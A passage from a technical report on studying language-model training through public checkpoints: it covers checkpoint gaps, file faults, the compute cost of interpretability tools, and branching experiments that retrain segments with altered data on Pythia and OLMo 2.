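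In six of 12 combinations of model size and training data, the preparation raised BLiMP scores at the last checkpoint but lowered the six-checkpoint average, or the reverse. This never happened with the average across the ten general benchmarks, probably because errors on individual benchmarks partly cancel. The last checkpoint is the only one of the six from after the decay, which may explain some of the differences on BLiMP.

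The swings were even larger in the longer runs. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on web text, the BLiMP effect was −0.7 points at 84 billion tokens and −15.5 at 100 billion. A study that measured only the finished model would have reported a severe loss of grammatical ability.

Testing six neighbouring checkpoints instead of one takes very little compute. For Pythia-1B and one million test tokens, it takes about two minutes on one A100, calculated at the training rate. But averaging over several thousand steps blurs the timing of a change, and it can't show whether another seed would give the same result.

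Looking at each run separately also helps. Michaelov and colleagues noticed an unusually wide confidence interval near the end of training in a group of GPT-2 models and traced it to a single checkpoint, step 256,000 of one run.

### Gaps between checkpoints

Researchers can date a change only to the interval between two checkpoints. Holmström and colleagues found that a 1.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model began to represent different languages in similar ways between steps 10,000 and 100,000, when one of their measures rose from 0.13 to 0.79. They describe the change as abrupt, but they had no usable checkpoint in between, so a gradual rise over those 90,000 steps, about 15% of the run, would have given the same results.

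A second measure rose between the same two checkpoints, so they can't show which measure rose first. This limits research on early warning signs, which has to show that an internal change came before a change in behaviour.

The change can also happen before the first checkpoint. In SmolLM3, the measure was already 0.81 at step 40,000, the earliest checkpoint Holmström and colleagues examined. The model had processed about 95 billion tokens by then (calculated from its total steps and tokens), so the similarity could have developed at any time before that.

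Pythia's extra checkpoints at powers of two make it much easier to tell when early changes happen. The table gives the calculated gap between checkpoints around several points in training.

| Change occurs near | Nearest checkpoints | Tokens between them |
|---|---|---|
| Step 50 | 32 and 64 | 67 million |
| Step 700 | 512 and 1,000 | 1.0 billion |
| Step 1,500 | 1,000 and 2,000 | 2.1 billion |
| Step 50,500 | 50,000 and 51,000 | 2.1 billion |

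Michaelov and colleagues found that predictions begin to reflect similarity in meaning between a word and its context after the first 10 to 100 steps. Pythia has three checkpoints in that range, at steps 16, 32 and 64. With one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the whole development would have occurred between the first two checkpoints.

The 1,000-step spacing between checkpoints is fine for studying slow changes late in training, but too coarse for short transitions early on, such as the formation of induction heads. The amount of data the model has seen grows by only 2% between steps 50,000 and 51,000, but doubles between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

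Pythia's 1,000-step checkpoint spacing is also too coarse for studying individual optimizer updates at any stage of training. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* tested whether recent changes in Pythia's weights help predict the next ones. Each "update" it analyzes combines 1,000 real updates, and each measurement uses five intervals before a checkpoint and five after it, a span of 21 billion tokens. The analysis starts at step 7,000 and does not use the extra early checkpoints, which are unevenly spaced.

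### Faults in released files

Some checkpoints are mislabeled. Holmström and colleagues found that 10 of the 40 BLOOM checkpoints they had collected formed five pairs of byte-identical files. One pair was the 560-million-parameter model's checkpoints for steps 10,000 and 500,000. The team couldn't tell which label in each pair was correct, so they discarded all 10 files. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this left no checkpoints before step 50,000 or after step 200,000.

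Undetected duplicates could look like a long period without change, or like an ability that appeared far too early. Researchers can find them by comparing the files' hashes (short codes calculated from their contents). Hugging Face, which hosts most of these models, lists hashes for large files, so researchers can often check before downloading anything. Measuring the distance between the weights of successive checkpoints can also reveal a mislabelled file, whose weights will probably be unusually far from those of its supposed neighbours.

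Numerical precision can cause errors even when the files are correct. Michaelov and colleagues ran all Pythia models in 32-bit precision because of a known problem with the 16-bit format used in training. Using 32-bit precision doubles the memory the weights need. Researchers who prefer 16-bit should first run a sample of text in both precisions and compare the probabilities. The same team left out one seed of the GPT-2 models because of a known issue with its medium-sized version, so it is worth reading a release's public issue reports before choosing checkpoints.

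Pythia also exists in two versions. EleutherAI labels the first round of training v0 and the controlled second round v1. Mixing them would bring back the training differences that the second round removed, and these could be mistaken for an effect of model size. Only v1 has checkpoints from before step 1,000, so readers can tell the versions apart by checking for them. Papers should state the exact repository and revision they used.

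A published loss curve may also combine more than one run, because developers restart runs after crashes and sometimes retrain models completely. Repeated or missing step numbers in the log are a warning sign. A stronger check is to calculate each checkpoint's loss on the next training batch and compare it with the logged loss. For all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, this would take about 1.7 A100-hours, assuming the same FLOP/s as in training.

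## What does it cost to run an interpretability tool at every checkpoint?

Researchers can run the same interpretability tool on every checkpoint and compare the results. On Pythia-1B, the fastest tools take seconds per checkpoint on one A100, and the slowest take about three hours. The table gives an approximate formula for each tool's compute, where N is the number of model parameters and T is the number of tokens the tool processes.

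| Tool | FLOP per checkpoint | One checkpoint | 154 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 6NT | 1.2 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Benchmark or linear probe | 2NT | 19 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Activation patching, 144 components | 146 × 2NT | 56 seconds | 2.4 hours |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | (2N + 12dF)T | 2.6 hours | 397 hours |
| Activation patching, 27,545 connections | 27,547 × 2NT | 3.0 hours | 455 hours |

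The calculated times assume that the chip runs as fast as it did when training Pythia-1B. They also assume one million tokens for the benchmark or probe, 1,000 pairs of 20-token prompts for patching (T counts one prompt from each pair), and 400 million tokens for the autoencoder. Here d is the width of the model's layers and F is the number of features in the autoencoder.

### Benchmarks and linear probes

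A benchmark only requires running the model on test text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, from the model's activations (the numbers one layer passes to the next). Researchers run the model once to collect the activations, then fit the probe to them. For a yes-or-no property, each pass over the data during fitting takes about 6d FLOP per token, where d is the number of activations per token. Even 100 passes add less than 0.1% to the compute needed to run Pythia-1B on the text. Fitting more probes to the same activations takes almost no extra compute.

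Benchmarks and probes can give different dates for the same ability. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Pythia-6.9B could choose the right verb after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". By step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly from the activations whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model still chose between the verb forms at chance level. Its output head did not yet turn that information into the right prediction, so a benchmark alone would have given too late a date for when the model began to represent subject number. Both tools can share the same forward passes, so it makes sense to run them together.

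Probes can also mislead in the other direction. Kendiukhov notes that a probe may pick up information the model never uses, or learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. To check for this, He and colleagues fitted probes to activations from before training, to the words of the prompt alone, and to random numbers. Each check requires fitting another probe, but only the first requires an additional checkpoint.

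### Circuits

A circuit is a set of model components that together produce a behaviour. Researchers can use activation patching to test whether a component belongs to a circuit. For example, they run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and on "The key to the cabinet", then run the second prompt again with one component's activation copied from the first. If the model now gives "are" a higher probability than "is", that component carries information about the subject's number.

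Each component needs its own forward pass. Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads and 16 feedforward layers, so testing them all takes 144 patched runs plus the two unpatched ones. A full circuit also specifies which components pass information to each other. Pythia-1B has 27,545 such connections if you count each attention head's three inputs separately, and patching each of them at one checkpoint takes about as long as training an autoencoder.

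Attribution patching avoids these repeated runs by estimating every effect at once:

effect of patching ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is a component's activation in the prompt under test, a′ is its activation in the other prompt, and m is the outcome of interest, such as the difference in log-probability between "are" and "is". Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all components and connections. The backward pass takes only 2N FLOPs per token because it skips the gradients for the weights. For Pythia-1B, the whole calculation takes 1.2 seconds, while reading the 2 GB checkpoint from a disk at 1 GB per second takes 2 seconds.

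The estimate assumes that the outcome changes linearly with the activation. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Using ten points raises the time to about 8.5 seconds. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used integrated gradients in *Crosscoding Through Time*. They caution that such methods don't strictly guarantee a causal relationship, although earlier research found that their results correlate strongly with those of real interventions. A reasonable plan is to run attribution patching at every checkpoint and confirm the most important components with activation patching at a few.

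In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna, Yu and Biderman used attribution patching with integrated gradients to follow circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The four tasks were subject-verb agreement, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, completing a date range with a later year, and working out which of two people receives an object. Models of different sizes acquired these abilities, and the types of attention heads behind them, after similar numbers of tokens. The individual heads performing a function could change during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. These results are encouraging for researchers whose compute limits them to studying circuits in small or fully trained models, though they cover only simple tasks.

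As He and colleagues point out, some of the scores that Tigges and colleagues gave to attention heads depend on the output head, which also changes during training. An attention head's score can therefore rise even if the attention head does the same thing as before.

### Training an autoencoder at every checkpoint

A sparse autoencoder represents each of a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognizable, such as plural nouns for people. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the active features. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total feature activity.

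The tool therefore takes much more compute than a probe. Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text to collect activations, which takes 2N FLOP per token. The encoder and decoder have about dF weights each, so training them takes another 6 × 2dF, or 12dF, FLOP per token.

Bayazit and colleagues' settings for Pythia-1B are a realistic example, with a width of 2,048, a dictionary of 16,384 features and 400 million tokens. Harvesting activations takes 2.1 A100-hours per checkpoint, and training the autoencoder takes another 0.4. The total is about 480 times the compute of a probe on one million tokens, mostly because the autoencoder needs 400 times as much text. Covering all 154 checkpoints would take 8% of the compute used to train Pythia-1B.

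Several choices change this figure:

- Harvesting from a middle layer can stop halfway through the model, which cuts the harvesting compute by about half.
- Autoencoders for all 16 layers can share one harvest. They would take about 9 A100-hours per checkpoint, or 1,400 for all 154.
- Training takes more compute than harvesting once the dictionary has more than N/(6d) features, about 81,000 for Pythia-1B.

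Storing the activations is rarely practical. In 16-bit format, one layer's activations for 400 million tokens take up 1.6 TB per checkpoint, or about 250 TB for all 154 checkpoints. The alternative is to pass the activations straight to the autoencoder and discard them, but then any later experiment requires running the model again.

Xu, Huang and colleagues reduced the compute needed with a method called SAE-Track (*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, 2024). They trained the first autoencoder from random weights and started each later one from the autoencoder for the previous checkpoint. Each later autoencoder needed less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. If the amount of harvested text falls by the same factor, covering all 154 Pythia-1B checkpoints would take about 22 A100-hours instead of 397.

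The method relies on activations changing little between checkpoints. Xu and colleagues prove that one training step changes them by less than a chosen amount if the learning rate is small enough. But their proof covers a single step of plain gradient descent, while Pythia was trained with Adam and most of its checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. The evidence that the method works therefore comes from their experiments on models with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

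In Pythia-410M, they found features for single tokens even before training. Features for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. The direction representing a feature often kept shifting after the feature's meaning had settled, so a change in direction alone doesn't show that the model has learned something new.

Interpreting features can take longer than the computing. Xu and colleagues labelled features by reading the text that activated them most, a method they acknowledge is subjective and hard to scale. They report statistics for 256 randomly chosen features. At one minute per feature, labelling 256 features separately at all 154 checkpoints would take about 660 hours.

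### Sharing one dictionary between checkpoints

When researchers train a separate autoencoder from scratch at each checkpoint, feature number 500 in one has no connection to feature number 500 in the next. A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints. For two checkpoints, it works as follows:

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b)

x̂₁ = D₁f + b₁ and x̂₂ = D₂f + b₂

The same token produces the activation x₁ in the earlier checkpoint and x₂ in the later one. Two encoders, E₁ and E₂, combine these activations into a single list of feature strengths f, with negative values set to zero. Two decoders, D₁ and D₂, then rebuild each checkpoint's activation from that list. Each feature has one strength for the token but a separate direction in each checkpoint. If the direction's length is near zero in the earlier checkpoint and substantial in the later one, the feature probably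 formed in between.

A crosscoder doesn't save compute compared with separate autoencoders, because it still harvests activations from every checkpoint and trains an encoder and decoder for each. The formula above gives about 5.2 A100-hours for a pair of Pythia-1B checkpoints and 7.7 for a triplet. Bayazit and colleagues report roughly 6 hours for a pair and 12 for a triplet on one 80 GB A100, so a compute estimate based on the formula should include a generous margin.

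They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of three models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families. The table shows some of their results, averaged over three crosscoder seeds. Dead features never became active on the test text. The loss columns show how much worse the model predicted text when it used the crosscoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations.

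| Model | Training tokens at each checkpoint | Dead features | Added loss, earliest checkpoint | Added loss, latest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128M, 1B | 9 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 1B, 4B | 1 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4B, 286B | 9 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1B | 1B, 4B, 286B | 19 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-1B | 2B, 4B | 0 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| OLMo-1B | 33B, 3,048B | 425 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

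Bayazit and colleagues conclude that crosscoders trained on checkpoints further apart have more dead features. The effect is large only in OLMo, where 425 dead features make up 2.6% of the dictionary. The added loss is a bigger concern, because it was highest for the latest checkpoint in every row of the table. This is partly because early checkpoints already predict text badly, so reconstruction errors raise their loss less. Even so, a crosscoder may miss some of what the finished model has learned.

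At one billion tokens, Pythia-1B relied on features for particular word fragments to match verbs to subjects. Later it relied more on features for grammatical categories, such as plural nouns for people. New grammatical features continued to appear after its accuracy levelled off at four billion tokens, so benchmark accuracy would not have revealed them. In BLOOM, features shared across languages gradually replaced language-specific ones, although Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages.

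This method is difficult to extend to every checkpoint. A crosscoder for all 154 Pythia-1B checkpoints would have 10.3 billion parameters, ten times as many as the model. Training separate crosscoders on all 153 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints would take about 920 A100-hours in total at the reported speed, but their dictionaries would be unrelated.

### Analysing weights instead of activations

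He and colleagues avoided harvesting activations by training a crosscoder on weights. They studied the output head, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. They trained on Pythia-1B's 50,304 rows instead of hundreds of millions of activations, and one dictionary could then cover 32 checkpoints.

| Model | Checkpoints in one dictionary | Reported GPU-hours | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|
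| 1B models, activations (Bayazit and colleagues) | 2 | 6 | A100 |
| 1B models, activations (Bayazit and colleagues) | 3 | 12 | A100 |
| Pythia-160M, weights (He and colleagues) | 32 | 4 to 24 | A100-class |
| Pythia-1B, weights (He and colleagues) | 32 | up to 12 | A100 |
| Pythia-6.9B, weights (He and colleagues) | 32 | 16 to 32 | A100- or H100-class |
| OLMo-2-7B, weights (He and colleagues) | 32 | 16 to 32 | A100- or H100-class |

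For comparison, a crosscoder on Pythia-1B's activations at 32 checkpoints would take about 83 A100-hours with 400 million tokens (calculated). Ge and colleagues, whose method He and colleagues adapted, used 800 million tokens, which would double the A100-hours.

The dictionary saves compute but covers only the output head, which holds about 10% of Pythia-1B's parameters. It reveals nothing directly about the layers that process the text. It did show that the output head reorganizes early in training, between about steps 512 and 1,600 in all three Pythia models. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest change came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, a similar fraction of training, but that result could have been due to chance.

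To test what sets this timing, He and colleagues trained four 31-million-parameter models, which took about 85 hours in total on Nvidia A40 chips. Raising the learning rate of the output head alone made its features peak earlier and closed the gap between probe and benchmark sooner, with little effect on the final loss. They ran each condition only once, and the effect may differ in larger models because the output head makes up about 42% of a model this small.

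### Has the model changed, or the tool?

Two autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn partly different features. If a feature disappears between two checkpoints with separately trained autoencoders, the model may have lost it, or the second autoencoder may have divided the same activations differently. SAE-Track starts each new autoencoder from the old one, so it has the opposite risk that a feature may seem to persist only because of that starting point. Xu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and concluded that the convergence they saw was a property of the model.

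The most direct control is to train several autoencoders with different seeds at the same checkpoint. The differences between them show how much the features vary when the model hasn't changed. All the seeds can use the same harvested activations, so each extra autoencoder for Pythia-1B takes 0.4 A100-hours instead of 2.6.

Another option is to train one autoencoder on the final checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the earlier ones. Any difference between checkpoints must then come from the model. But it may not suit the early checkpoints. When He and colleagues tried this with Pythia-160M's output head, the autoencoder failed to reconstruct early checkpoints. This method can show when the final model's features appeared, but it misses features that vanished before the final checkpoint.

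The table gives the calculated cost of these designs for one layer of Pythia-1B.

| Design | A100-hours |
|---|---|
| Final checkpoint's autoencoder applied to 1M tokens at all 154 | 3.5 |
| SAE-Track at all 154 | 22 |
| Separate autoencoder at all 154 | 397 |
| The same, with two extra seeds at ten checkpoints | 406 |
| The same, with two extra seeds at every checkpoint | 530 |

Running the tool with extra seeds at ten checkpoints adds only 2% to the compute, so there is little reason to omit them. But this tests only the tool, so it can't show whether a model trained with another seed would develop the same features.

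Varying the seed also doesn't test whether a result depends on the tool's settings. He and colleagues sorted the output head's features by whether they lasted throughout training, faded early or appeared late. In Pythia-1B, 22% of features lasted throughout with a dictionary of 8,192 features, compared with 64% with a dictionary of 24,576. Changing only the dictionary's seed in Pythia-160M moved the corresponding percentages by about one point. The timing of the reorganization was much more robust, with 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries giving the same window. Researchers should therefore repeat at least one analysis with a different dictionary size.

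It also helps to check each dictionary in more than one way. A smaller dictionary for Pythia-160M captured 78% of the variance in the output head's weights, but replacing the real weights with its reconstruction raised the final model's loss by 3.76, enough to ruin its predictions.

Removing a feature and measuring the effect on the model is a more direct test of whether it matters. Bayazit and colleagues did this for the ten most important features in each grammar task. They then compared two ways of judging which checkpoint relied more on a feature, one based on the lengths of the feature's directions and the other on its estimated effect on the task. For one task, comparing the Pythia-1B checkpoints at 128 million and one billion training tokens, the correlation with the measured effect of removal was 0.32 for the lengths and 0.93 for the estimates. Direction lengths need no further compute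 once the crosscoder is trained, but they can be a poor guide to what the model uses. The estimates require only some additional forward and backward passes on a few thousand prompts.

### Choosing a subset of checkpoints

Measuring fewer checkpoints is the simplest way to reduce the bill. Separate autoencoders at 32 Pythia-1B checkpoints would take 83 A100-hours instead of 397. He and colleagues chose their 32 before fitting any dictionary and concentrated them early in training:

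| Part of training | Checkpoints used | Checkpoints available |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 9,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Steps 10,000 to 46,000 | 4 | 37 |
| Steps 47,000 to 143,000 | 8 | 97 |

This suits a study that isn't focused on a particular point in training, because models change fastest near the start. Fixing the list of checkpoints in advance also prevents researchers from choosing ones that happen to support their hypothesis.

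Bayazit and colleagues instead first measured accuracy on subject-verb agreement and the similarity of middle-layer activations across checkpoints, then trained crosscoders where these shifted. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and four billion tokens, so they took three of their four checkpoints from that period. The fourth came from near the end of training. In OLMo, activations kept changing long after accuracy had mostly levelled off. Screening by accuracy alone would have missed these later changes.

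Such a screen takes less than an hour for all 154 Pythia-1B checkpoints and can save hundreds of hours of autoencoder training. But researchers who rely on it may overlook changes it can't detect. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of checkpoints can influence the conclusions. Adding a few evenly spaced checkpoints would reduce this risk somewhat.

Researchers can date one feature that appears once and stays by repeatedly halving the interval in which it must have appeared. Ten checkpoints, including the first and last, are enough to narrow the date to the gap between two neighbouring Pythia checkpoints. Using a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, this would take about 26 A100-hours in total. The method fails if the feature comes and goes, or if different autoencoders don't find it reliably.

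The choice of checkpoints can also change which features a shared dictionary learns. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features were strong early in training and then faded. When they fitted another dictionary for the same model to 32 checkpoints starting at step 256, that share fell to 0.02%. The first OLMo-2-7B checkpoint available in their study was at step 150, so the near absence of such features in that model may reflect the missing earlier checkpoints rather than a difference between the models.

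Checkpoints left out of the subset can be used to test, with little compute, whether it was dense enough. He et al. estimated the dictionary's settings for eight omitted checkpoints by interpolating between their neighbours, without further training. For Pythia-160M, the reconstructions were almost as good as for the checkpoints used in fitting. All eight came from step 10,000 or later, so the test supports wide spacing late in training but not during the early reorganization. In Pythia-1B, the same test worked at six of the eight steps and failed at 113,000 and 123,000, on either side of an unusual checkpoint at step 116,000 that was in the subset.

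## What can be learned by repeating only part of a training run?

To test what caused a change in a model, researchers alter something and train again, but they don't always have to start from the beginning. In a method called branching, they resume a run from a checkpoint under changed conditions and compare the result with an unchanged control. A branch that repeats 7% of a run uses 7% of the run's compute.

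### How branching works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the text a model saw between steps 2,000 and 2,500 taught it a particular fact. The experiment goes as follows:

1. Load the checkpoint from step 2,000, including the weights, the optimizer state, and the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data.
2. Train on the original batches up to step 2,500. This is the control branch.
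3. Load the same checkpoint again and replace the documents that mention the fact.
4. Train on the altered batches up to step 2,500, with every other setting unchanged.
5. Give both models the same test and compare their scores.

Both branches have the same initial weights and the same first 2,000 steps, so neither can explain a difference between them. Each item in the checkpoint matters for a different reason:

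| Missing item | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Optimizer state | The first updates are too large for many weights |
| Schedule position | The learning rate jumps. At Pythia's step 133,000 it is about 11% of its peak (calculated), so restarting at the peak would make it nine times too high |
| Data position | The branch repeats or skips text and no longer matches the original run |
| Random-number state | Random parts of training differ, such as dropout, which switches off random activations. Pythia used no dropout |

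These errors matter most when they affect only one branch. If both branches start without the optimizer state, the comparison is still fair, although it describes a model recovering from a disruption. A researcher who compares a changed branch with the published model instead of a control run may mistake the effects of the error for effects of the change.

### Why the optimizer state matters

Adam changes each weight at each step by

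−η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m and v are the running averages of the gradient and its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero.)

For many weights, the gradient is mostly noise that changes sign from batch to batch, so m stays small compared with √v. With Pythia's settings, a weight whose gradient is pure noise typically moves by about 23% of η per step (calculated). Right after a reset, both averages come from a single gradient, so m/√v is 1 or −1 and such a weight moves by the full η, about four times its usual step.

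The averages recover quickly. After 100 steps of Pythia's training, less than 1% of v comes from before the reset. A missing optimizer state therefore matters more for a branch of 150 steps than for one of 10,000, though the weights may never return to the path they would have followed.

*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) compared resuming training with and without the optimizer state. For each of seven seeds, Kim trained a 31-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text for 5,000 steps, copied it, and trained the copies for another 2,500. The copies that kept their optimizer state reached an average perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 23.92, while those with a new optimizer reached 23.27. The copy with a new optimizer did better for every seed.

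The reset copies also received a new learning-rate schedule, so the experiment doesn't show that resetting the optimizer is harmless. Their learning rate rose back to its peak and then fell over the 2,500 steps. The other copies continued the old schedule, in which the rate had already fallen to about 30% of its peak (calculated, assuming it ends at zero). Kim notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the reset from that of the new schedule.

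The result shows how much a mismatch between branches can distort a comparison. The gap of 0.65 was 34 times its standard deviation across seeds, even though all the copies had the same starting weights and training text. If a researcher had changed the data in one branch and also reset its optimizer and schedule, the reset could easily have hidden the effect of the new data.

A loaded checkpoint should have the same loss as the original, but checking this isn't sufficient, because two models with identical predictions can train very differently. In a 123.8-million-parameter model, Kim multiplied some weight matrices by a constant and divided their partners by the same constant, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. The validation loss changed by less than 0.0001. But after 5,000 more steps with a reset optimizer, the edited model had a perplexity of 24.62, compared with 20.84 for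 the unedited one, because Adam's updates had become too small for the enlarged matrices and too large for the shrunken ones. Kim made this imbalance large on purpose.

A stronger check is to train without changes up to the next public checkpoint and compare the weights and test scores. For Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model, 1,000 steps take about 50 A100-hours.

### Which suites can researchers branch from?

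Researchers have run such experiments with both Pythia and OLMo 2. Biderman and colleagues resumed training Pythia models with their optimizer states, many of which are now public. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) resumed training the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from its public checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000, using the original optimizer state and schedule.

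If the state is missing for an early checkpoint, retraining up to that point may be practical. Nadkarni and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from scratch for 10,000 steps on the original batches to get a checkpoint every 500 steps. This would take about 105 H100-hours at the training speed Ai2 reports (calculated), or 0.5% of the model's first training stage.

One could rebuild Adam's averages for a late checkpoint by loading the weights and running the preceding 100 batches through the model without updating it. This would take about 5 A100-hours for Pythia-1.4B. The averages would be approximate, because the real ones come from slightly earlier weights, so both branches should start from the same rebuilt state.

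### Pythia's pronoun experiment

Biderman and colleagues used branching to test whether the frequency of gendered pronouns in the training data affects a model's gender bias. They took four of the models trained on deduplicated data (70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) and repeated the last 21 billion tokens, or 7%, of their training. The text and its order stayed the same, except that feminine pronouns replaced the masculine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also ran a longer version covering the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%.

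Comparing models trained on two different corpora would not have isolated the effect of the pronouns, because the corpora would also differ in many other ways. The team considered it essential to repeat the exact sequence of data because even its order may affect bias.

They measured the effect with two bias benchmarks:

- In their version of WinoBias, the model reads a sentence with two occupations and chooses between a masculine and a feminine pronoun for one of them. The score is the share of choices that match the stereotype, so 0.5 means no bias. The score fell at every size. The largest model went from favouring stereotypical answers to favouring the opposite.
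- CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more likely. It also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with.

The change did little harm to language ability. There was no major drop in accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

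The bias results are hard to interpret. A fall towards 0.5 on WinoBias could mean that the model associates occupations less with gender, or only that it now prefers feminine pronouns everywhere, since a model that always chose the feminine pronoun would score about 0.5 if half of the stereotypical answers are feminine. The largest model's score fell below 0.5, which suggests that a general preference for feminine pronouns was not the only cause. The CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and the team left open whether the bias itself was changing or the benchmark was unreliable.

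The table gives the calculated compute for each branch. The team ran the 21% version only for the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Last 7% (A100-hours) | Last 21% (A100-hours) | Full run (A100-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 36 | 107 | 510 |
| 410M | 178 | 533 | 2,540 |
| 1.4B | 498 | 1,495 | 7,120 |
| 6.9B | 2,345 | 7,035 | 33,500 |

The five branches the team ran add up to about 4,550 A100-hours, compared with 43,670 for retraining all four models in full. At $2.94 per A100-hour, the price derived earlier from the team's estimate, the shorter 1.4-billion-parameter branch would cost about $1,500 and the longer one about $4,400.

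The original models served as the comparison, so the team didn't need to run control branches. The paper reports no repeated branches. Adding controls and repeats would take considerably more compute. If a branch covers a fraction f of the run, r repeats of both the control and the changed version take 2rf times the compute of the full run. With three repeats, this is 42% of a full run for the 7% branch and 126% for the 21% branch, which is still far less than six complete runs.

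### Rewriting History

Nadkarni and colleagues developed a general method for this kind of experiment. It has three stages:

1. Choose test questions on which the model shows the behaviour of interest at a certain checkpoint.
2. Find the documents in the preceding batches that might have caused it.
3. Change those documents, retrain over the segment, and test the new model on the chosen questions.

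In their first study, they asked whether models learn a fact from documents that mention both of its parts, such as "France" and "Paris". They counted a fact as learned at the first checkpoint where the model picked the right answer from a list of candidates and then kept picking it. The model had to stay right up to step 10,000 if it had 1 billion parameters and step 30,000 if it had 7 billion, which reduced the number of lucky guesses counted as learning. At least 80% of the facts that met this rule did so by step 4,000 in the smaller model and step 3,000 in the larger one, so the team could study most of the learning with very early branches.

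They repeated 500 steps of the smaller model or 150 steps of the larger one, at two points in each run, and trained every version five times. To prevent a model from learning certain facts, they replaced the relevant documents with unrelated ones from the next segment. To make it learn other facts sooner, they moved relevant documents earlier in the run. Over 96% of the replacement documents had exactly the same number of tokens as the originals, which kept other changes to the batches small.

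| Change to the segment | Share of documents replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that mention both parts of a fact | 0.5% to 4.7% | Accuracy on these facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above the baseline |
| Remove documents that mention either part | 17% to 44% | Accuracy fell to the baseline |
| Add documents that mention both parts | 1.3% to 9.9% | Accuracy on these facts rose, but not to 100% |

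The baseline is the score from always choosing the most common answer for that type of fact.

The results support a causal link between these documents and the facts. Accuracy on all other facts barely changed, even when the team replaced up to 44% of the documents, which makes it unlikely that they had simply damaged the model. Replacing the documents with others about the same type of relation, but not the same pair of names, had a similar effect to replacing them with random text, so the specific pair seems to matter.

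Documents that mention both parts explain only some of the learning. The model may have learned the rest from earlier batches, or by combining documents that each mention only one part. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it changed only one segment.

Many exam questions have no obvious pair of names to search for, so for three multiple-choice benchmarks the team used two search methods to find 1,000 related documents per question. BM25 ranks documents by shared keywords, and DPR compares numerical representations of their meaning. Removing the documents BM25 found had a larger effect on all three benchmarks than removing those DPR found. The table shows the accuracy for BM25, averaged over three runs.

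| Benchmark and model | Learned questions: control | Documents removed | Unlearned questions: control | Documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1B | 89.8% | 76.0% | 21.3% | 29.1% |
| MMLU, 7B | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenBookQA, 1B | 88.7% | 70.2% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| SciQ, 1B | 89.8% | 48.3% | 20.4% | 47.1% |
| SciQ, 7B | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

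The search methods were imprecise. Depending on the benchmark and method, GPT-5 judged that only 10% to 61% of a sample of the matched documents contained enough information to answer the question. The effects might be larger with a better way of finding the documents, such as the attribution scores discussed in the next section.

The team also repeated a version of the pronoun experiment much earlier in training, at steps 5,500 to 6,000 for the 1-billion-parameter model and steps 2,000 to 2,150 for the 7-billion-parameter model. They tested stereotypically male and female occupations separately and changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned those occupations. For the male group they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones, and for the female group they did the reverse. Bias fell in both groups and at both sizes, although they changed less than 1% of the tokens. A general preference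 for one gender can't explain both results, so this is stronger evidence than the Pythia experiment. However, the tests for the larger model used only 29 and 18 sentence pairs.

Nadkarni and colleagues don't report GPU-hours, but the training speeds that Ai2 publishes for OLMo 2 allow an estimate:

| Model | Steps repeated | Tokens | H100-hours per branch (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 500 | 1.05 billion | 5 |
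| OLMo 2 7B | 150 | 0.63 billion | 17 |

The main experiment on facts needed about 80 branches, if the versions that removed and added documents shared their controls. Training those branches would take about 900 H100-hours, or $1,800 at $2 per hour, compared with 108,000 H100-hours for the first training stage of the 7-billion-parameter model alone. Loading the model, searching the documents and running the tests would add to this. Each branch tested dozens or hundreds of facts at once, so the cost per fact was much lower.

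### Identical branches drift apart

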